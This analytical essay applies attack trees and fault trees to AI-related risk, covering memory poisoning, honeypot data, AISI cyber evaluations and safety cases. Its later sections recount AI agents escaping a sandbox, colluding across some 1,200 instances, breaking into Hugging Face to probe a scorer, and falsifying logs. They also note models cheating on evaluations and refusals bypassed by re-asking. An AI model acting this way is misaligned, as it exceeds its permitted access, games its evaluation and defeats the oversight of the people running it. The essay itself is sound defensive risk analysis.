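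The 2 percent figure is invented, and actual rates can be far higher. Chu cites an attack called MINJA that planted false entries in an agent's memory with 98.2 percent success, using only ordinary queries. Even a low rate justifies pruning only if something limits the number of attempts. A crime syndicate with a 2 percent chance of getting an infiltrator hired by an AI company can't send 100 applicants without someone noticing, but a program that writes e-mails can easily send 100 variations.

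Detection is one such limit. Suppose each failed e-mail has a 10 percent chance of getting the sender blocked for good. If the attacker keeps trying until he succeeds or is blocked, his chance of success is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10), or about 17 percent. If half the failures get him blocked, it falls to 4 percent. Alerts and logs are therefore among the most useful countermeasures against cheap attacks. Nagaraja and Bahsi leave them out of their scores because alerts and logs don't make any single attempt harder.

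Blocking an attacker is less effective if he can return under a new name. If the attacker in the 17 percent case can return under nine new names, his chance of success rises to 84 percent. New e-mail addresses are nearly free, but if the booking platform accepted support requests only from customers who had paid, each new name would cost him the price of a booking. The price of a new identity may be the most useful monetary cost an analyst can add to this tree.

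Attempts may also depend on one another. An average success rate of 2 percent could mean that 2 percent of assistants always obey a certain e-mail and the rest never do. Then sending 100 copies to the same assistant still has only a 2 percent chance of working, while sending one copy to each of 100 assistants has an 87 percent chance that at least one obeys. A particular company is therefore protected against repeated copies of the e-mail, but an attacker who will accept any victim can still succeed by sending it to many companies. Real models fall between this case and full independence because the same message can get different responses, which is why Bazinska and colleagues ran each attack several times. An attacker can also learn from failures, as the one who probed the e-mail responder did, which makes later attempts more likely to work than the first.

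An analyst who wants to prune by success rate should therefore record the cost of one attempt, its chance of success, the chance that a failure gets the attacker blocked, and the cost of starting again.

### What attackers did to a decoy

In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) set up four decoy servers to collect evidence about what attackers try. The servers imitated Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own computers. They required no password and returned prepared answers without running a model. In the 84 days ending on September 20, 2026, they received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses.

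About 79 percent of the requests were only for information, such as which models the server offered. Some of these came from companies and researchers who scan the whole internet for legitimate reasons. Another 19 percent were attempts to use a model, and more than half of those contained simple arithmetic problems, probably to check that the model worked.

The attacks among the rest included attempts to read passwords and cloud credentials by entering file paths in place of a model's name. Other visitors tried to install software that mines cryptocurrency, or to create a model that would ask its users for Bitcoin. There were also direct prompt injections, including requests that the model translate its hidden instructions into French and attempts to make it read or write files. The decoys recorded no indirect injections.

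In the trees, by contrast, attacks that begin with injected instructions score highest. But the decoys could hardly have attracted indirect injection, because they read no mail or web pages and held no customer records. A malicious customer of the booking platform wouldn't look for a bare model server either. The study shows what people do when they find free computing power with no password, and those people are different adversaries, with a different goal, from the ones in the trees.

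It does show that a tree for a language-model application should include attacks on the underlying server, which an analyst who thought only about what someone might say to the model would miss. Many of the visitors were looking for unprotected access or a known software flaw, as work-averse attackers would. Nagaraja and Bahsi's tree for making records unavailable covers some of these attacks, since it lists weak authentication and missing limits on requests.

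The decoys also showed how easily attackers can repeat requests. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy. But half of the addresses that contacted a decoy sent it no more than two or three requests, so blocking an address after ten would not have affected them. Elzer and colleagues suggest that some large campaigns may spread their requests over many addresses.

Counting requests doesn't measure harm, because one e-mail that extracts the customer database matters more than thousands of questions about which models are available. To test the trees' rankings, researchers would need a decoy assistant more like the booking platform, with a working model, invented customer records and a public support address. They could then compare the order the tree had predicted with the e-mails that arrived and the ones that extracted records.

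## Attackers who use AI: how fast the values on the leaves expire

Some visitors to the decoy servers wanted to run a language model at someone else's expense. A capable model can also do much of the technical work of an attack, so an attacker with one needs less skill and fewer paid helpers. If an analyst pruned a leaf because the adversary couldn't program, or couldn't pay a programmer for six months, that attack may now be within the adversary's reach even though the system hasn't changed.

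### A simulated attack with 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones to see how much of an attack a model can carry out alone. The network has about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

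In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Further results followed within months:

| Reported | Model | Attempts that finished |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
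| May 2026 | Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI | 1 of 10 |
| July 2026 | The two best results to date | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

The July figures come from UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By then, four publicly released closed-weight models had completed the attack.

A real company would be harder to attack than the test network. The evaluators gave the models access to the network, which had a deliberate route to the goal and no defenders, and didn't penalise them for setting off alarms. In attack-tree terms, they supplied the leaf "get into the network" and set the risk of detection to zero. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. In July 2026 AISI also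 reported that it had found models cheating in all its cyber evaluations, which can inflate scores if undetected.

As with injected e-mails, even a low chance of success matters if attempts are cheap. A run on the simulated network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. At $46 a run, one of RAND's amateurs, with a $1,000 budget, could afford 21 attempts. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of success, he would have an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If each failure also had a 20 percent chance of getting him permanently shut out, his overall chance would be at most 36 percent.

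### How long a pruned leaf stays pruned

AISI also measures how quickly models improve. It gives them shorter tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website, and compares their success rates with the time a human expert would need. From these it estimates how long a task can take an expert before the model's success rate falls below 80 percent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was 16 minutes.

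In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Leaving out any one model puts the later estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

An analyst can use the doubling time to estimate when a pruned leaf will expire:

months left = doubling time × log₂(hours the step needs ÷ hours models manage)

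Suppose an analyst has pruned a step because it takes a skilled person 40 hours and the models available to the adversary can handle only 5-hour tasks. If that limit doubles every 4.7 months, the models will reach 40-hour tasks after three doublings, or about 14 months.

| Assumption | Months until models manage 40 hours |
|---|---|
| Models manage 5 hours and double every 4.7 months | 14 |
| The doubling time is 4.1 months | 12 |
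| The doubling time is 8 months | 24 |
| Models already manage 12 hours | 8 |
| The adversary's models are 4 to 7 months behind the best | 18 to 21 |

The calculation assumes that the trend continues, which AISI does not claim. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have since done much better than the trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. The 5-hour starting point is invented and already too low for the strongest models. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. The longest takes 12 hours, so these tests can't show at what task length the model would begin to fail, and a 40-hour step is much longer than any of them.

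The leaf also has to resemble AISI's tasks, which are self-contained and cover only some of the skills a real attack needs. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. If the step is half as long as the analyst thought, the leaf's value will expire one doubling time earlier than predicted.

Two other choices make the date too late for a defender to rely on. AISI limited each model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it could compare models over time, but an attacker can pay for more, and AISI used up to 100 million on the simulated network. The 80 percent threshold is also stricter than an attacker needs if he can try again. A model that completes a 40-hour step one time in ten may be good enough for him.

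The formula is therefore more useful for scheduling reviews than for guaranteeing safety. If the length of task that models can manage doubles every 4.7 months, it grows almost sixfold in a year. An analyst who reviews a tree annually should therefore assume that any step up to about six times longer than models can manage now will become possible before the next review. Writing the date and the assumed model next to each leaf pruned for lack of skill would help.

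### Models that anyone can download

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so its developer has no more control over its users than it would over someone who stole the weights. An attacker who avoided closed models for fear of exposure may soon have an open-weight alternative.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On the shorter tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On the simulated networks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. Safeguards hardly impeded the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got around this by asking again a few times.

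Kimi K3 fits the same pattern. It averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 for Opus 4.6, which is about five months older. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3's weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

The lag varies from leaf to leaf. In a test on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the leading American models turned an average of 20 into exploits that could run arbitrary code, while Kimi K3 turned none. An analyst should therefore not simply add 4 to 7 months to the expiry date of a step that requires a new browser exploit. AISI also warned that its estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will match Mythos Preview.

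### One ransomware attack, with and without AI

An expiry date doesn't tell a defender how many attackers will use a newly possible attack or how often they will succeed. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate both. The project, led by the AI-risk organization SaferAI, modeled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model has the same form:

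yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Murray and colleagues considered attack trees but decided against them. A tree describes one network, so it can't represent thousands of different ones, and they had neither the data nor enough expert time to fill in so many leaves. They instead built each model from steps in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalog that groups attackers' methods under 14 aims. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so each model is in effect an attack tree with one large AND node.

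When a step has alternatives below it, the attacker in these models can try all of them at an OR node but only one at a CHOICE node. If two methods each work half the time, independently, his chance of success is 75 percent at an OR node and 50 percent at a CHOICE node. AI may therefore help an attacker without improving either method, by letting him try both when he once had time for only one.

In the most detailed example, an experienced criminal group breaks into a small or medium-sized company through a flaw in an application exposed to the internet. The group copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom. These are the most likely values for each step, with AI meaning the models available in October 2025:

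| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Break into the network | 60% | 66% |
| Run the group's programs | 50% | 61% |
| Gain an administrator's powers | 70% | 76% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% | 70% |
| Encrypt the data | 80% | 82% |
| Complete four easier steps | 59% | 59% |
| All of these | 6.4% | 10% |

Murray and colleagues didn't ask how AI would affect steps that already succeeded at least 85 percent of the time, so the value for the four easier steps stays the same here. No step improves by more than 11 percentage points, but together the gains raise the attack's chance of success by about 60 percent.

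Without AI, the model assumes ten such groups making 200 attempts each per year. That gives 128 successful attacks at about $0.8 million each, or $102 million in damage. The estimates with AI are far less precise. When the researchers drew each factor's value at random from its full range of estimates, 90 percent of the results fell between $9 million and $1.7 billion, a roughly 200-fold range.

Estimating the effect of AI took a lot of expert time. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The nine estimated the effect of AI on the ransomware attack, discussed their answers and then estimated again. They differed most over the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, which, unlike probabilities, have no natural upper limit. For one factor, an expert's value with AI's help was only a third of the value without it, perhaps because the expert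 had overlooked the earlier figure.

For the other eight kinds of attack, a language model simulated five experts. On the ransomware attack, its probabilities were within 6 percent of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts expected a much larger increase in total damage, in some cases more than ten times as large. The values with AI in the table also come from the simulated experts.

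AI increased the expected damage in seven of the nine models. In the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the expected damage fell. This is weak evidence that AI hinders those attackers, because the drop was partly due to the simulated experts giving narrower ranges than the original estimates. The estimates also depend on tests that have little connection to some steps of an attack. For example, experts had to judge how much AI would help in ransom negotiations from its ability to solve puzzles that include code-breaking.

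Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, which also predate Mythos Preview by about six months. The models are more useful for seeing which assumption matters and where experts disagree.

### Costs that AI may not reduce

The experts who discussed the ransomware attack named several obstacles that better programming would not remove. Ransomware developers usually let affiliates carry out the attacks, and getting accepted as an affiliate may be harder than the technical work. LockBit, for example, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Victims also have to believe the threat, which favors well-known groups. Other experts replied that newcomers could use old published ransomware, particularly in countries with weak law enforcement.

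The experts also disagreed about how many more attacks an existing group would make. AI could save most of the time spent finding flaws and writing exploits, but more attacks might attract police attention. They were just as divided on whether a model that is good at programming would help extract a ransom. Some thought it could find more valuable data to threaten the victim with, or write more persuasively. Others thought payment depended on company policy and that professional negotiators would be far better than the AI.

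Other costs are harder to judge because neither AISI's tests nor the SaferAI models measure them. An AI model can explain how to steal a car through its headlight wiring, but the thief still has to go to the car and pull off the bumper. It can help a spy find an employee with debts and write to him, but the employee will still want money and may report the offer. It can suggest ways to launder a ransom, but the criminal still needs accounts and people willing to move the money.

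AI may reduce the number of people who have to risk prison to carry out an attack, though it does not shorten the sentence each of them faces. If a model does the work of nine accomplices, the attacker no longer has to recruit them or worry that they will talk. A defender who assumes that large conspiracies will leak, as the Brennan Center task force did, should check how many of the conspirators supply only technical labor.

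| Leaf value | Likely effect of AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skill and hours of work | Falls quickly | AISI's measurements |
| Cost of developing an exploit | Falls, mostly with the best closed models | Tests on browser flaws |
| Chance of detection | Could rise or fall | Experts disagree |
| Reputation among criminals | Changes little | Expert opinion, disputed |
| Physical access, bribes, money laundering | Changes less than technical work | Reasoning from the steps involved |
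| Penalty if caught | Unchanged, but fewer people may face it | Reasoning from the steps involved |

The costs that AI doesn't reduce set a minimum price for an attack. Suppose an attack needs $50,000 of programming, a $20,000 bribe and $10,000 to launder the proceeds. If AI cuts the programming to $5,000, the total falls from $80,000 to $35,000. Even if the programming were free, the attack would cost $30,000, which an adversary with $25,000 still couldn't afford.

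But if another attack in the tree consists only of $100,000 of programming, the same saving cuts its cost to $10,000, making it the cheapest attack and one this adversary can afford. The cost of the bribe protects the system only if every attack requires a bribe. An analyst can test this by setting the cost of every technical leaf to nearly zero and recalculating the tree.

An attack requires as much skill as its hardest step, so AI changes little if it helps only with the easier ones. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) therefore recommends testing AI on the bottlenecks of typical attacks. It identifies these bottlenecks from records of real break-ins and experts' estimates of the relative cost of each phase.

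### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how the institute's engineers tested whether models could find misconfigurations in its own cloud systems. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used open-weight models to respond to an attack by OpenAI's models in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

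A defender with access to the best closed models has a head start of several months over an attacker who must wait for an open-weight equivalent. Finding a flaw in that time helps only if the software's users install the fix. Murray and colleagues left improvements in defense out of their calculations because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster. Their estimates may therefore be too high if defenders keep up.

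Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* cites skeptics who think the danger is exaggerated, because GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and GPT-5.5's release did not lead to a catastrophe. This is evidence against an immediate collapse of security, but a few quiet months are weak evidence about whether attackers will change their habits. In the earlier example of a mass attacker, the old exploit netted $60,000 and a new one only $40,000, because it cost $50,000 to develop. If AI cuts the development cost to $5,000, the new exploit nets $85,000 and the attacker has a good reason to switch.

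Some countermeasures work just as well against attackers who use AI. If a company keeps tested backups disconnected from its network, encrypting its working files does much less damage, whether a person or an AI wrote the ransomware. If such backups reduced the chance that the encryption step succeeds from 82 percent to 20 percent, the chance that the whole ransomware attack succeeds would fall from about 10 percent to 2.5 percent. The attackers could still threaten to publish the data they copied.

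## When the AI system itself causes the failure

When a ransomware gang uses a language model, the gang still decides whom to attack, but an AI system can also cause harm that nobody asked for. If a model misreads a sensor and opens the wrong valve, it has failed much as the valve itself might fail, and an analyst can treat the error as an accident with a probability. A model that breaks into a computer to get the answer to its task is acting like an intruder, even if no person wanted a break-in, so analysing that failure calls for something closer to an attack tree.

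### Fault trees and their arithmetic

Engineers analyze accidents with fault trees. The accident is at the top, the leaves are failures of single components, and each leaf has a probability instead of an attacker's cost. *Querying Fault and Attack Trees* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2024) dates the method to the early 1960s and notes that US aviation and nuclear regulators require it. The counterpart of an attack is a minimal cut set, a set of failures that together cause the accident but would not if any one were missing.

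If the failures are independent, the analyst multiplies their probabilities at an AND node. At an OR node, he works out the chance that none of the failures happens and subtracts it from 1:

AND: p × q

OR: 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − q)

Suppose a hospital loses power if the grid fails and the backup generator doesn't start, or if the main switchboard burns out. Each year the grid has a 10 percent chance of failing and the switchboard has a 0.1 percent chance of burning out. The generator fails to start 2 percent of the time. The chance that the grid and the generator both fail is 0.2 percent, so the chance that the hospital loses power in a given year is 1 − 0.998 × 0.999, or about 0.3 percent.

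Nobody chooses how the hospital loses power, so this OR rule adds every way it could happen to the total. The OR rule for the safe takes only the cheapest way in, because a burglar chooses one.

The calculation goes wrong if the failures share a cause. Suppose there is also a 1 percent chance each year of a flood that cuts off grid power and disables the generator in the basement. The chance of losing power rises to about 1.3 percent, more than four times the first answer. Giving the flood its own leaf and counting it once, as with the guard's bribe, corrects the error.

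Analysts can combine fault trees with attack trees. Nicoletti and colleagues took a published fault tree for unsafe drinking water and replaced its single leaf for a deliberate threat with an attack tree for contaminating the supply. An analyst can then ask whether an attacker with a budget of 30 could raise the chance of unsafe water to 12 percent.

### A fault tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for an accident that has never happened. They considered an AI that designs better and better successors until one of them is far more intelligent than people and able to dominate the world. A catastrophe requires six conditions:

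- It is possible for an AI to improve itself this far.
- People build an AI that can start the process.
- Containment fails, so the AI gains the power to dominate humanity.
- People's attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on them.

Because the six conditions meet at AND nodes, preventing any one of them prevents the catastrophe. The conditions below them mostly branch into alternatives. For example, people might build the first such AI by copying a human brain in software or by creating a program that is especially good at AI research. Barrett and Baum also marked where five kinds of intervention would act, including review boards for risky projects and other AIs that keep a dangerous one in check. Several branches have a leaf for "other" possibilities, like Schneier's "unknown attack".

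Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they considered many of the values too uncertain. In places they also didn't know whether to draw an AND node or an OR node, and they labeled such a node "AND/OR?". For example, a developer might build in four kinds of safety measure before the AI starts improving itself: safe final goals, goals that stay stable, openness to correction, and any other measures. The goals become unsafe only if all four fail when one measure is enough, but after a single failure when the developer needs all four.

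Whether the node is labelled AND or OR matters a great deal. If each measure fails independently with probability 30 percent, the goals become unsafe with probability 0.8 percent under AND and 76 percent under OR. Better estimates of the 30 percent would not close that gap. Barrett and Baum suggested giving each version of the node a probability, but for now those probabilities would mostly be guesses.

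Independence is just as doubtful here as in the flooded basement. Suppose half of all developers are careful, with a 10 percent chance of failing at containment and the same chance of failing at goal safety, while the other half are careless, with a 90 percent chance of failing at each. The average probability of each failure is 50 percent, so multiplying gives 25 percent for both. The true figure is 41 percent, because careless developers tend to fail at both. An analyst who multiplies the probabilities of six such conditions can make a catastrophe look very unlikely simply because the list is long.

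*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports a similar limit in analyses of AI catastrophes more generally. These analyses describe how harm could occur, but decision-makers can't easily use them to rank countermeasures or set a threshold for acceptable risk.

### A system that searches for a way through

A fault tree's probabilities describe events that nothing is trying to cause, so they don't apply when an AI agent works toward a goal by trying one approach after another.

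Suppose an agent runs in a sandbox with 50 features, each of which has a 5 percent chance of containing a flaw that lets the agent out. The sandbox will typically have two or three flaws. An agent that isn't looking for them would have to trigger one by accident, which might happen once in thousands of runs. An agent that tries every feature, and can exploit any flaw it finds, gets out whenever there is at least one. The chance of that is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92 percent. Even an agent with no hostility toward its owner can get out this way if it keeps trying and the easiest open path leads out of the sandbox.

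The analyst can then treat the agent as an adversary and translate the leaf values:

| For a human attacker | For an AI system |
|---|---|
| Money | Computing time, and the tools, accounts and connections it has |
| Skill | Its results on tests of the step |
| Chance of detection | Chance that monitoring notices and someone acts in time |
| Willingness to break rules | How often it takes forbidden routes in tests |
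| Accomplices | Other agents it can communicate with |

Access is the hardest of these to set in advance. An agent that uses enough computing time working on a flaw in the sandbox may gain a network connection, whereas a burglar can't easily turn money into a badge without finding someone to bribe. The analyst therefore has to recalculate the tree with the access each successful step would provide.

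Stopping a dangerous run requires monitoring to flag it and staff to respond in time. If monitoring flags 80 percent of dangerous runs and staff respond in time to half of the warnings, they stop only 40 percent of the runs. A better monitor would raise that to 50 percent at most.

### From pruning to an inability argument

A developer who prunes an attack because its AI system can't carry it out is making an inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes this as a claim that the system could not cause serious harm even if it attempted to. An inability argument is usually part of a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a given use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

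Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out such an argument for cyberattacks. They came from GovAI and the UK AI Safety Institute, as AISI was then called. Their template starts with a harm and ends with a test score:

| Stage | Example in the template |
|---|---|
| Harm | The model creates an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks |
| Threat | It helps a technical person without security expertise attack critical infrastructure |
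| Required tasks | Finding flaws in software, and exploiting them |
| Test | Two sets of puzzles in which the solver must break in to retrieve a hidden string |
| Threshold | The score of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level of attacker up |
| Result needed | The score stays below the threshold |

The developer argues from the bottom of the table to the top. If the model scores below the threshold, it can't do the task well enough to turn the non-expert into an apprentice, so it doesn't make this threat worse. The attacker must both find and exploit a flaw (an AND node), so a low score on either set of puzzles is enough to prune the threat.

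The threats are alternatives, so a low score on one doesn't rule out the others. Goemans and colleagues proposed testing at least the "easiest" ones, because a model that can't carry those out probably can't carry out harder ones. That works if the same things are hard for people and models. An analyst who ranks threats by how hard they are for people may test one that is hard for a model and skip one that is easy for it.

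The developer also has to defend each link between the stages. The chosen threats must include the easiest, the puzzles must resemble real attacks, and the threshold must mark a real difference in ability. The test procedure must suit the threat, and the recorded scores must be correct. The testers must have got the best performance out of the model, using suitable tools and extra training where a serious attacker would. The model must not have hidden its ability on purpose. If the developer is 95 percent sure of each of these seven claims, and they are independent, the whole argument has about a 70 percent chance of holding. Goemans and colleagues treated the claims as true or false but suggested attaching probabilities to them in later work.

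Besides known attacks, the template covers new kinds of attack, which nobody can test in advance. For these, Goemans and colleagues relied on watching for them after release and withdrawing the model if necessary. They acknowledged that harm might come faster than the response, and that a developer has strong incentives not to withdraw a product. A model that anyone can download can't be withdrawn at all.

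The template was written for models that help human attackers, and its writers considered threats from AI acting on its own still "speculative". The same steps work for an autonomous system if the analyst removes the human attacker from the threat scenario and tests the model with the tools and access it will have.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

Within two years one developer could no longer make the inability argument for its strongest model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has a High and a Critical threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches the Critical threshold if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

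| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|
| February | Releases the first model it treats as High |
| August 7 | Cannot rule out that its unreleased model Astra is Critical |
| September 1 | Declares Astra Critical |
| September 3 | Releases it as GPT-6 Astra |

In its August 7 statement in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that Astra's early results were too strong to rule out that it could do these things, but did not confirm that it could. This is the relevant date for pruning, because a defender has to restore a pruned attack once the evidence no longer shows that the system can't carry it out, even without proof that it can. OpenAI acted on this weaker finding by pausing internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements.

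OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by September the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. In a test on 20 recently disclosed browser flaws, it also found and used two that nobody had reported. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) nevertheless calls the model the most capable the company has broadly deployed.

The case for releasing Astra therefore rests on other claims. OpenAI tried to guard separately against people misusing the model and against the model taking unauthorized actions. For misuse, it reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to get around its restrictions, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. For unauthorized actions, it relied on training and on monitors that can stop the model. Claims that the model will not assist or carry out an attack,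 or that it would be caught, are weaker reasons to prune a branch of an attack tree than a claim that it cannot do so.

### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026, which did not involve Astra, had already tested those weaker reasons. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. The main model was an internal research prototype, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see its full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents escaped their isolation and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

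OpenAI's assumption about access failed first. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could install software through an internal service that had one. They found previously unknown flaws in the service and got it to connect to the internet for them. Online, they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed by mistake. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but an agent that controlled the service had the service's access as well as its own.

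Its assumption about cooperation also failed. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the same service, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research. Roughly 700 took part in the attack. The investigators concluded that the group reached some goals that single agents of similar ability probably could not have.

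Suppose an attack needs three steps, and each agent has a 1 percent chance of solving any one of them. An agent working alone has a one-in-a-million chance of completing all three, so if 1,200 agents work separately, the chance that any of them succeeds is about 0.1 percent. If they share what they find, each step needs only one success among the 1,200, and the group is almost certain to complete all three. An inability argument based on tests of single agents would therefore be wrong about the group, even though it was correct about each agent.

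METR's investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's automatic scorer worked. OpenAI had never seen a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and almost all the tasks the agents discussed were among those. Many agents had already worked out the string they were supposed to retrieve, but they believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained it by the intended method. The scorer made no such check, so the attack could not improve their scores. An analyst who calculated the agents' gain from the real scoring rule would have found none and pruned the attack from the tree.

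Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. An adversary profile that gave each agent only the goal of passing its own test would have left out this behavior. Other agents refused to join, and at least one hesitated but went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to.

Detection failed mostly because people did not act on the evidence they had. An internal team noticed forbidden messages and internet access in late May. On June 27, staff followed an alert to similar activity but advised that the tests could continue, according to OpenAI's technical report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring would have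 alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but the investigators had improved the monitors knowing what to look for.

METR's findings have limits. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, and there were so many records that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they considered unreliable. In about 7 percent of the records they examined, agents had falsified some of the recorded actions, though only in small ways. Anyone who prunes an attack from the tree because logs would reveal it should check whether the system under test can write to those logs.

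### Attacks that are not on the list

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned about advanced AI, has a more fundamental objection than the failure of any one assumption. In a 2017 dialogue, he distinguished the "security mindset" from ordinary paranoia. An ordinarily paranoid designer imagines attacks and blocks each one, for instance by encrypting the file of users' passwords in case someone steals it. A designer with the security mindset stores only scrambled values from which nobody can feasibly recover a good password, so there is no password file to steal. The second design depends much less on the designer having anticipated every attack.

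By this standard, drawing a tree and pruning it is ordinary paranoia, because the analyst can only list attacks he can imagine. A system that searches better than he does will find others. The more capable the system, the less complete the tree and the higher the stakes. The student teams who used STRIDE missed nearly two thirds of the threats in a printed catalog, and nobody has a comparable list of what a more capable machine might try.

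Yudkowsky calls a related problem the "nearest unblocked strategy". If designers forbid the method a system has found for pursuing its goal, the system will tend to use the most similar method they haven't forbidden. Something very like this happened at OpenAI. In early July, after the agents' activity had crashed the internal software service, staff removed the credentials the agents had been using, blocked the known flaws and rebuilt the service, which also erased the agents' messages. Tests resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had found another way to leave messages in the same service.

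Goemans and colleagues concede much of this, calling uncertainty about whether an analysis is complete "perhaps the core challenge" for AI safety cases. Predictions about what an AI system can do are no more reliable. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network without a planted route for the attacker, and expected no model released in 2026 to break it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts.

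No system can do everything, and developers can measure what a given one can do on a given date. GPT-5.6 Sol failed the same AISI test on every attempt. The agents in the July incident never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period METR studied, though hundreds of them tried for days. A model that fails at the simplest version of a step, even with good tools and many attempts, probably can't do the hard version this month.

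That reply holds for weak models and steps far beyond them. It is much less convincing for steps close to the limit of a model's abilities, because pruning a step requires an upper bound on what the model can do, and tests give only a lower bound. AISI said that its own results show minimum capabilities. A low score can also be misleading, as it would have been for the July agents. They would have scored close to zero for legitimate work on the tasks nobody had solved, some of which were impossible, while they were breaking into another company.

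The objection is strongest against pruning by skill and weaker when the defender removes a path. If OpenAI had installed the necessary software in each sandbox beforehand and disconnected the internal service, the agents could not have used flaws in the service, known or unknown. They might still have found flaws in the sandbox, but the defender would have had fewer assumptions to check.

### Accidents in which every part works

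Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects to building the analysis from a list of failures. She argues that serious accidents in complex systems often come from interactions among parts that all work as designed. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Most likely, the landing legs jolted a sensor as they unfolded, and the software treated the signal as touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The sensor and the software both did what their specifications required, so a fault tree with leaves for a broken sensor and a broken engine would have missed this accident.

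Leveson's method, system-theoretic process analysis, treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst lists the losses to prevent, then diagrams who or what controls each process and what feedback they receive. For each control action, the analyst asks whether it would be dangerous to omit it, take it, take it at the wrong time, stop it too soon or continue it too long. The last step is to look for reasons a controller might act in any of these dangerous ways, such as missing or misleading feedback.

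This method suits the July incident better than a tree does. The controllers were the people who could stop the tests, and their dangerous actions were letting the tests continue in June and restarting them in July, neither of which required any part to break. A team had seen the forbidden messages in May, but the leaders responding to the outage in July did not grasp their significance. A diagram of who reported what to whom might have exposed the gap.

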